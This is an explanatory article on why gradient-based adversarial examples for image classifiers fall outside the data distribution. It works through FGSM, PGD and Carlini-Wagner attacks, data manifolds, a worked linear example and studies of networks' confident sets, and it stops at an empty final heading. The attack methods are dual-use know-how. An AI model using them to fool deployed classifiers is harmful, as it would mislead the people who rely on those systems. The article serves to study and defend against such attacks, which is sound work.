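# Why gradient-based adversarial examples fall outside the data distribution, and how distribution-constrained methods differ

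## How does gradient descent make an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output, or a particular output that the builder chose. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph that most people would never notice makes an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, switch from the right label to an absurd one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs of unrelated things, each by a barely visible amount, until AlexNet, a prominent image network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

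Attackers usually find such changes by following gradients. The calculation contains no term for what real photographs look like, so the results may not resemble anything a camera would produce. Researchers have studied whether they do, partly to defend classifiers and partly to learn how models behave by testing them on constructed inputs. Some have built methods that search only among realistic inputs. All of this work uses the ordinary gradient method as its baseline.

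### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale scan from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 of them, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. With each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image is a point $x$ in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. A classifier $f$ maps that point to $K$ probabilities, one for each class, which add up to one. In a neural network the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns raw scores $Z(x)$, called logits, into probabilities:

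$$f(x)_k = \frac{e^{Z(x)_k}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Training requires a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log f(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is zero when the classifier gives $y$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, moving the weights a small step against the gradient, and repeating this over many images.

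An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Computing it requires almost no extra work, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the weight gradients during training, can compute this one too.

### The general recipe

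Choose a target output $p^*$, a starting input $x_0$ and some measure $d$ of the distance between two outputs. Then take repeated small steps downhill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \, \nabla_x \, d\big(f(x_t),\, p^*\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the search stops once $f(x_t)$ is close enough to $p^*$. If $p^*$ puts all its probability on one wrong class and $d$ is the cross-entropy, then $d$ is the loss for that class, and the procedure is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the attacker uses gradient ascent to increase the loss for the true class, which pushes the output away from the correct answer.

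The target can be an uncertain prediction. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates corgis from loaves of bread, with a target of 0.5 for each. The inputs that produce a given output form a level set of the classifier, which is normally vast. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 unknowns, and fixing ten probabilities that must sum to one gives only nine equations, so the solutions generally form a 3,063-dimensional set. Gradient descent finds one of these solutions, and which one it finds depends on the starting point and the stepping rule.

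Szegedy and colleagues wrote the problem with an extra term for the size of the change. For a starting image $x_0$ and a wrong class $t$, they looked for the change $r$ that minimises

$$c\,\|r\| + L(x_0 + r,\, t)$$

with every pixel of $x_0 + r$ still between 0 and 1. They solved it with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS and searched over the constant $c$, which sets how much a small change matters relative to a successful one. This works, but it is slow.

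### The standard attacks

A much faster version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

$$x = x_0 + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_0, y)\big)$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. This is the untargeted method with a single step.

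According to Goodfellow and colleagues, one crude step is enough because many tiny changes add up when they all push the score the same way. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with $n$ weights of average size $m$. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\epsilon = 8/255$, this is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by less than $2m$ if the weights are similar in size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave enough like them near a given image for this step to work. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read, the method caused a simple softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its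 wrong answers. On GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, $\epsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file, was enough to change the label of an image.

The number $\epsilon$ is a norm bound, a limit on the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. A change that is harder to see can have a larger $L_2$ size. For example, shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is hard to see and has an $L_\infty$ size of only 0.03, but its $L_2$ size is about 1.7. The $L_2$ size is only 1 when one pixel of a greyscale image turns from black to white, which is easy to see. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm perfectly matches human judgement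 of similarity, and they use these three largely because earlier work did.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the sign step with a smaller step size and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. The update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x_0)}\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

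where $B_\epsilon(x_0)$ is the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of the starting image, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside that set to the nearest point inside it. For the $L_\infty$ norm this projection is trivial: if a value has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from where it began, reset it to the limit. In practice the attacker also clips values to the valid range between 0 and 1, begins from a random point inside the ball, and runs the whole thing several times.

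Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, yet their losses were nearly equal. From this, the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse inputs, and they called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". Experiments support the conjecture, but it has not been proved. Robey (2024) points out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that the loss of a deep network is not a concave function of the change to the input, so nothing guarantees that a gradient search has found the worst case. PGD is still the default, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

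Carlini and Wagner's own attack looks for the smallest change that works, where PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x_0+\delta)_i - Z(x_0+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The second term is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class $t$. It stops falling once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$, so an attacker who wants the model to misclassify with high confidence sets $\kappa$ higher. A binary search finds a suitable $c$. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner optimise a new variable $w$ and set the pixel to $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$. They also restart from several random points near the image, since a single descent can get stuck.

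Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $d$, and the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had suggested most often. Their preferred term only registers which class is ahead, so it is not literally a distance to a target output. A variant in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) is closer to a literal distance. It compares the Euclidean distance from the network's output to the target class's vector with the distance to the nearest other class's vector.

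### Starting from a photograph or from noise

The starting point $x_0$ does not have to be a real image. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) started from the average of all the images in ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, plus a little random noise. It then followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable. The paper also fooled networks without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutated random pixels and kept the best results. On a digit classifier, this algorithm reached 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations, with images that look like static. On the ImageNet network, only 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99% after 20,000 generations.

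Two searches with the same target can produce very different images, depending on where they start. A search from a photograph of a lion stops almost at once and the result still looks like a lion, while one from noise ends at something that looks like noise with a few suggestive textures. A norm bound is useful only when the search starts from a real image, because it keeps the result close to an image whose appearance is worth preserving.

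### Distribution, manifold and typical set

Saying that such inputs are unrealistic requires some account of what realistic inputs are. Take a 28-by-28 scan of a handwritten 7. The standard assumption is that real scans are draws from a probability distribution $p(x)$ over all possible lists of 784 numbers, the data distribution. An input is off-distribution if it is so improbable under $p(x)$ that sampling would practically never produce it or anything like it. (The "anything like it" matters, since no exact scan is ever likely to recur.)

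Nearly all of the 784-dimensional space is empty in this sense. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that choosing every pixel at random would practically never produce a natural image. Real images also vary smoothly. The 7 is still a 7 if it is slanted a little or its stroke is thicker. A few such factors account for most of the differences between one 7 and another, which suggests that real scans lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than 784, called the data manifold. Studies of common image collections estimate that its dimension is orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues treat an exact surface as a modelling choice, however. The data might instead cluster around a surface, or the number of dimensions might differ from place to place.

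The typical set is the region that holds nearly all the probability, and it need not include the points where the density is highest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bell curve in many dimensions, centred on a uniformly grey image, which has the highest density. Almost all samples from a $d$-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, which is $28\sigma$ for a 28-by-28 image. The density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of roughly $e^{392}$, or $10^{170}$, but there is so much more volume at that distance that it still holds nearly all the probability. In practice, no sample would be plain grey. Formally, the typical set contains the inputs whose value of $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average over the distribution.

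Something similar happens with a model trained on real images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing on black backgrounds. An entirely black image received the highest density of any input its testers tried, yet they never saw the model generate one. Still, the bell curve is an unusually simple case. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that the notion is hard to extend beyond simple distributions, such as those whose components are independent, and pixels are far from independent.

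### Improbable, off the manifold, or odd to look at

These terms make it easy to confuse the claims that an adversarial example is improbable, that it lies off the manifold, and that it looks odd to a person. An input can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

In *PixelDefend*, Song et al. (2017) made adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 images of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. People could barely see the difference, but a model of the data distribution assigned the altered images systematically lower likelihoods. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so low probability alone does not explain why a classifier errs.

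Displacement from the manifold can be just as invisible. In EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, certain background pixels have the same value in every image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, observe that changing one of those pixels gives an image zero probability under the data distribution. A change of one grey level would be enough. Conversely, a 7 written by someone with a broken wrist may look very odd and be very rare, but it belongs on the manifold because it is a genuine handwritten 7. And if scanner noise scatters real scans slightly around the manifold, a small enough displacement can take an input off the manifold without making it improbable.

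The claims also require different evidence. Showing that an example is improbable requires an estimate of $p(x)$, showing that it lies off the data surface requires measuring its distance to an estimate of that surface, and showing that it looks odd requires people to look at it.

### Generative models

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for handwritten digits, let alone photographs. Researchers use a generative model in its place, a network that learns from real examples either to produce new ones or to assign them probabilities. Many of these models draw a list of random numbers $z$, called a latent code, and turn it into an image $x = g(z)$; the space of possible codes is the latent space. A variational autoencoder learns $g$ together with an encoder that maps images back to codes. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns $g$ in competition with a second network that tries to tell generated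 images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new one by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. Normalising flows use an invertible $g$, which makes the probability of any given image computable. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, the one that Song and colleagues used, predict each pixel from those before it and multiply the results:

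$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Flows and autoregressive models give a likelihood directly, and variational autoencoders give an approximate one. For GANs, Nalisnick and colleagues note, even an approximation is difficult. But Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report that diffusion models and some GANs produce better samples than variational autoencoders and flows. They attribute the gap to the data lying on a manifold, a thin surface within the input space. Training by maximum likelihood fits a density that fills the whole space, and data on a thin surface have no such density. On MNIST, Booth and colleagues' GAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 11.83 and their variational autoencoder 72.33, where lower means better samples. A researcher who wants to measure how improbable an input is will therefore tend to choose a different model from a researcher who wants to generate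 realistic inputs.

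## Why does nothing in the method keep the result close to real data?

The standard attacks minimise an expression that depends on the classifier's output $f(x)$ and, usually, on the distance from a starting input $x_0$. This expression does not include $p(x)$, the probability of the input under the data distribution. Two inputs with the same output and the same distance from $x_0$ therefore get the same score, even if only one of them could be a real photograph.

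The classifier's output cannot stand in for the missing term. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier would report

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all the classes. Suppose every class density at some input were a billion times smaller. The numerator and denominator would shrink together, and the output would stay the same. A 99% probability for "lion" therefore means only that lion beats the other classes as an account of the input. The input itself may be one that would practically never occur.

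Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for the unrecognisable images that networks label with near certainty was that a network that learns $p(y \mid x)$ divides the whole input space into class regions, and a class's region can be much larger than the part its training examples occupy. They suggested that a model of the joint density $p(y, x)$ would be harder to fool, because its user could discount a confident label wherever $p(x)$ was low. Nguyen and colleagues could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make the related point that current classifiers learn to tell object classes from one another but not from arbitrary non-objects.

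An attacker could put the term in by hand and minimise

$$d\big(f(x),\, p^*\big) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much realism matters. This requires a generative model to supply $p(x)$. Booth and colleagues, who describe the results of ordinary perturbation as "extremely unlikely in realistic situations", use $p(x)$ as the prior of a sampler.

Without a term that favours realistic inputs, nothing corrects a search that moves away from them. Whether the search moves away depends on the particular network's gradient, and several theorems describe when a trained network's gradient points off the data manifold.

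### How many inputs give the same output

A search can end at an unrealistic input only if that input satisfies its target, and nearly all the inputs that do are unrealistic. *Feature Gradient Flow for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Garneau and Fletcher, 2023) makes the counting argument precise for level sets. For a smooth classifier with $D$ inputs and $K$ outputs, the Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input value. The outputs sum to one, so at most $K-1$ rows of this table are independent. Wherever exactly $K-1$ rows are independent, the space around the input splits into $K-1$ (possibly curved) directions that change the output and $D-K+1$ directions that leave it exactly the same.

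For MNIST that makes $784 - 10 + 1 = 775$ directions, and for ImageNet photographs at the usual 224 × 224 size, 149,529. An attacker who only needs one class to score highest has even more freedom, because the condition is then an inequality and the acceptable inputs fill a region with all $D$ dimensions.

Moving along a level set can change what a picture shows. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes an invertible network built in 2018 to demonstrate this. Its designers could alter the content of an image without changing the input to the final classifier.

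Some inputs in a level set are realistic. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the real images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 dimensions. If the manifold of real images crosses a level set at all, then, barring coincidences, the nine equations that fix the output leave an intersection of $20 - 9 = 11$ dimensions. The realistic solutions are therefore an 11-dimensional subset of a 3,063-dimensional set. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) stresses the same gap in dimension, called codimension, because many directions lead off the manifold when low-dimensional data sit in a high-dimensional space.

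Gradient search stops at the first acceptable point on its path, without looking for the small part of the level set near real data. For example, the attack in *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) had an $L_2$ limit of 1,000, but two 400 × 400 colour images with values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 693 apart. The limit therefore had no effect, and the changes were small only because the attack stopped as soon as the label changed.

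In the same study, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the input space real images take up by fitting a box around each class. If the cube of all possible images has a volume of 1, the average box for photographs of vegetable seeds had a volume of roughly $e^{-2{,}500}$ at 32 × 32 pixels and $e^{-80{,}000}$ at 96 × 96. The exact exponents are not very reliable because the researchers had to pad each class to at least 30,000 images with flipped, cropped and filtered copies. Even so, a search that ignores $p(x)$ has no realistic chance of landing in such a box by luck. Attacks also became easier at higher resolutions, and the researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks explains this.

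### A worked example with 101 coordinates

A small linear classifier shows how a search can leave the data distribution while barely moving. Each input has one major coordinate $s$ and 100 minor coordinates $m_1, \ldots, m_{100}$. In class A, $s$ follows a bell curve with mean +2 and standard deviation 1, and in class B the mean is −2. The minor coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 in both classes, independently of everything else, so they carry no information about the class. The classifier computes the logit

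$$z = s + 0.2\,(m_1 + \cdots + m_{100})$$

and answers A when $z > 0$.

The weights of 0.2 are useless, but they barely affect accuracy on ordinary test data. The sum of the minor coordinates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$, so it contributes a standard deviation of only 0.02 to the logit, compared with 1 for $s$. Setting these weights to zero would raise accuracy from about 97.7% by only roughly 0.002 percentage points.

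The minor coordinates account for 80% of the gradient's squared length. The gradient of $z$ is $w = (1, 0.2, \ldots, 0.2)$, so its squared length is $1 + 100 \times 0.04 = 5$, and the minor coordinates contribute 4 of the 5.

Now attack a central member of class A, with $s = 2$ and every minor coordinate at 0. Its logit is 2, and the attacker wants to bring it to 0, the boundary between the classes. The shortest route to a flat boundary runs straight along the gradient, and its length is the logit divided by the length of $w$, a quantity that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, calls a normalised margin. Here it is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. The change itself is

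$$\delta = -\frac{2}{5}\,w = (-0.4,\, -0.08, \ldots, -0.08)$$

The new logit is $1.6 - 0.2 \times 100 \times 0.08 = 0$, as required. Plain gradient descent finds the same point because the gradient of a linear classifier has the same direction everywhere.

A shift of 0.08 is eight standard deviations for a minor coordinate, and all 100 of them shift together. For a bell curve, moving $k$ standard deviations from the mean lowers the natural logarithm of the density by $k^2/2$, in units called nats. The shift in the minor coordinates therefore lowers the log density by $100 \times 8^2/2 = 3{,}200$ nats, and the change in $s$ lowers it by another 0.08. The density at the new point is lower by a factor of about $e^{3{,}200}$. The sum of the minor coordinates has moved by 80 of its own standard deviations.

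Changing $s$ alone takes a move of length 2, more than twice as far, but lowers the log-density under class A by only $2^2/2 = 2$ nats. About 2.3% of real members of the class have an $s$ at least that low.

The least improbable change of all comes from measuring each step against the natural spread of the data. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which here is diagonal with entries $1, 0.0001, \ldots, 0.0001$. The cost in nats of a change $\delta$ from the class mean is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, and the change has to satisfy $w^\top \delta = -2$. Setting the derivative of the cost equal to a multiple $\mu$ of the derivative of the constraint gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \mu w$, and so

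$$\delta = \mu\,\Sigma w, \qquad \mu = \frac{-2}{w^\top \Sigma w} = \frac{-2}{1.0004}$$

The solution is proportional to the covariance times the weights, whereas the ordinary attack is proportional to the weights alone. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks each minor component of the change by a factor of 10,000 and leaves the $s$ component the same. The solution lowers $s$ by 1.9992 and each minor coordinate by 0.00004, which is 0.004 standard deviations.

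| Change that reaches the boundary | Shift in $s$ | Shift in each minor coordinate | $L_2$ length | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $L_2$ change | −0.40 | −0.080 (8 s.d.) | 0.89 | 3,200 |
| Smallest $L_\infty$ change (sign step) | −0.095 | −0.095 (9.5 s.d.) | 0.96 | 4,535 |
| Along $s$ only | −2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Density-weighted | −1.9992 | −0.00004 (0.004 s.d.) | 2.00 | 2.0 |

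The sign step does worst at staying close to real data because it moves every coordinate by the same amount, whatever its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues described this mechanism, in which many small changes add up.

Many deep networks are linear within separate regions of the input space, though not across the whole of it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of weighted sums and simple cut-off functions divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and computes a linear function plus a constant inside each. The calculation above is exact for a change that stays within one polytope. The example assumes weights like the 0.2s, and whether a real network has such weights depends on its training.

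### What a norm bound limits

A norm bound restricts how far an input may move, but the example shows that it does little to keep the result probable. If changes may have an $L_2$ length of at most 1, the bound allows the smallest attack, which has length 0.89, but forbids the realistic change, which has length 2. Among all the successful changes within the bound, the least improbable lowers $s$ by 0.8 and each minor coordinate by 0.06, and it still reduces the log-probability by 1,800 nats. Tightening the bound to 0.9 would make the result even less probable, because it would force a larger share of the change into the minor coordinates.

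Up to a constant, the squared $L_2$ distance from $x_0$ is the negative log-density of a Gaussian centred on $x_0$ with equal variance in every direction. An attacker who penalises that distance is in effect using this Gaussian as a model of the data, but in the example the true variances differ by a factor of 10,000.

Images show the same mismatch between the size of a change and its effect on probability. Shifting a handwritten 7 one pixel to the side flips many pixels between black and white, so the change is large by the usual norms, yet the shifted image is about as probable as the original. Faint noise over the whole scan can be a much smaller change by the same norms but make the image much less probable. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that barely visible changes lowered an image's likelihood.

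### When the search starts from noise

A search that starts from a real image at least begins with a realistic input, but when it starts from noise, the input has to become realistic during the search, and nothing in the objective favors that.

Even a perfect classifier would not keep the result close to real data. In the 101-coordinate example, the ideal classifier correctly ignores the minor coordinates, and its logit is $4s$. If the attack starts at $s = 0$ with every minor coordinate at 1, each minor coordinate is 100 standard deviations from its mean. Gradient ascent raises $s$ until the classifier is as confident as the attacker likes, but it leaves the minor coordinates at 1. The final input's log-density is about 500,000 nats lower than that of a typical member of the class.

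Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images but ran into roughly this problem with real networks. Besides their pixel-by-pixel searches, they evolved pictures with a program that favours symmetry and repeated patterns, and after 5,000 generations the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 88%. The pictures often contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so it didn't have to produce the rest of the ball. Adding a penalty on large pixel values, a very rough stand-in for $p(x)$, to their gradient method made the images more recognisable and lowered the confidence slightly.

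They also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images, to teach them what an unrealistic image is. On MNIST, evolution still found new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained network also put into the new class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of program. It had apparently learned the style of the program more than the difference between real and unreal images.

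Networks that resist small attacks can have the same weakness. Reznik and colleagues describe how Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) searched pixel space for images that two classifiers would label differently. When both classifiers had been trained on attacked images (adversarial training), people often could not recognise anything in the resulting images.

### Measuring the inputs a network is confident about

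Counting equations shows that a network could be confident about a vast set of unrealistic inputs. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure that set. For a class $c$, they define the network's "perceptual manifold" as

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

that is, every possible image to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample from it, they draw an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$ uphill, clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10 they collected a million samples this way.

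They then estimated the dimension of the sample cloud by two methods. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line and $D$ if every direction varies equally. The other method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a high-dimensional cloud these distances are almost the same, and the method estimates the dimension from the distribution of their ratio. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

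| Network | Input dimensions | Participation ratio, real images of a class | Participation ratio, confident set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The neighbour method gave about 20 for real CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's confident set. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the researchers used a similarity threshold of 0.6, about twice what a photograph of a cat scores against "an image of a cat". A string of random letters produced a set as large as "a photo of a bedroom", and all the samples looked like noise.

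Salvatore and colleagues argue from these gaps that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They also propose this misalignment as the origin of adversarial examples. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" nearly fill the space, every picture of a dog has one of them close by. In their toy model, the confident set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position. Each dimension it lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, because 1/6 is the variance of the difference between two random pixel values. In a 3,072-dimensional space, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

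The theory predicts that robust networks should have smaller confident sets. The researchers tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, using robust accuracy figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional confident sets, and a group of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Recognisable samples appeared only where the dimension was lowest. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and their participation ratios were between 80 and 140. In a network with 43%, the ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000 and none of the samples was recognisable.

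The sampling method largely determines the headline dimensions. A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, have a participation ratio of about $D/(1 + D/N)$, where $N$ is the number of samples. That is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what the study reports for standard networks. The searches started from noise and hardly moved, so the end points were spread out in nearly the same way as the starting points. This still shows that nearly every noise image has a confident "cat" right next to it, but that is a finding about distance, expressed as a dimension. The dependence on sampling also weakens the study's result that confident sets with a higher dimension lie closer to random images, because both numbers come from the same runs and a short search guarantees a high dimension.

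A set's dimension also doesn't determine its volume. A cube with sides of one half has all 3,072 dimensions, yet it fills only $2^{-3{,}072}$ of the space of images. Strictly speaking, the confident set of any continuous classifier has all $D$ dimensions unless it is empty, since a small enough change to any pixel leaves the probability above 0.9. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure of 10 or 20 describes photographs in a dataset, not all the images that a person would confidently call a cat. That larger set includes the same photographs with every pattern of faint speckle added, and speckle varies in every direction.

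The correlation with robust accuracy is better evidence, since the leaderboard's robustness scores come from separate attacks on real test images. But the fixed threshold of 0.9 complicates the comparison. Standard networks often give real images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give 60% to 70% to the test images they classify correctly. A probability of 0.9 is therefore ordinary for a standard network but extreme for a robust one, which could account for part of the difference in dimension.

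The earlier paper *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) supports the claim about size but not the correlation. Its method does not depend on the shape of a noise cloud. The researchers cut a random flat slice of the input space through a training image from another class, then searched the slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class. By the rule for intersecting surfaces, if slices of dimension $k$ are just large enough for the search to succeed reliably, the set of such inputs has about $D - k$ dimensions. For a standard network, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class.

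In that study, though, higher dimension went with better accuracy and better resistance to random noise and 15 common kinds of image damage, such as blur. The later paper, which Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli also worked on, reports the opposite trend for attacks. Both results can be true, because Fort and colleagues did not measure resistance to attacks in the earlier comparison. Until someone applies both methods to the same networks, it is hard to tell whether the trends differ because of the kind of robustness or the way dimension was measured.

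## Why do a trained network's gradients point away from the data?

The 101-coordinate example assumed a classifier with useless weights of 0.2 on coordinates that hardly vary. A real network can have such weights because training starts from random weights and may never change some of them.

Suppose a corner pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training scan. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value that the weight multiplies, so the weight for this pixel always has a gradient of 0 and keeps its random starting value. It has no effect on real scans, but it can affect the network's output once an attacker brightens the pixel.

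### Weights that training never updates

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended this reasoning to any data that lie in a flat subspace. Suppose each input has $d$ numbers and all the data lie in a subspace $P$ with $d-\ell$ dimensions, which leaves $\ell$ directions that the data never use. The network has $m$ hidden neurons:

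$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \, \max(0,\; w_i^\top x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted label. Each entry of a weight vector $w_i$ is initially drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. Each output weight $u_i$ is set at random to $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed. Gradient descent then trains the $w_i$ with two-class cross-entropy.

Every update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. The inputs all lie in $P$, so the update does too, and the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$ never changes.

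At an input $x_0$ in $P$, only the $k$ neurons with $w_i^\top x_0 \geq 0$ are active, and the gradient of the output is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over those neurons. Along each unused direction, this sum has $k$ random terms, each with variance $\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{d}$. Over all $\ell$ unused directions, the squared length therefore averages $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem guarantees at least half of that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights:

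$$\left\| \Pi_{P^\perp} \frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x} \right\| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps only the part of the gradient orthogonal to $P$. The bound depends on the fraction of neurons that are active, $k/m$, and the fraction of directions that the data leave unused, $\ell/d$.

For MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. If the data lay exactly in those 153 dimensions and half the neurons were active, the bound would be about 0.45. An output of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the predicted label. If the gradient stayed constant, a change of length $3/0.45 \approx 6.7$ would reduce that output to zero. By comparison, an input whose entries are all about 1 has length 28.

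Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, so few weights are completely frozen. But training corrects a weight slowly if its input barely varies. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, the speed is proportional to the input's variance, so in the 101-coordinate example, training would correct the weights on the minor coordinates 10,000 times more slowly than the weight on the major one. The minor weights would start at around 0.1 in size and could stay there for a long time.

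### How small a change flips the label

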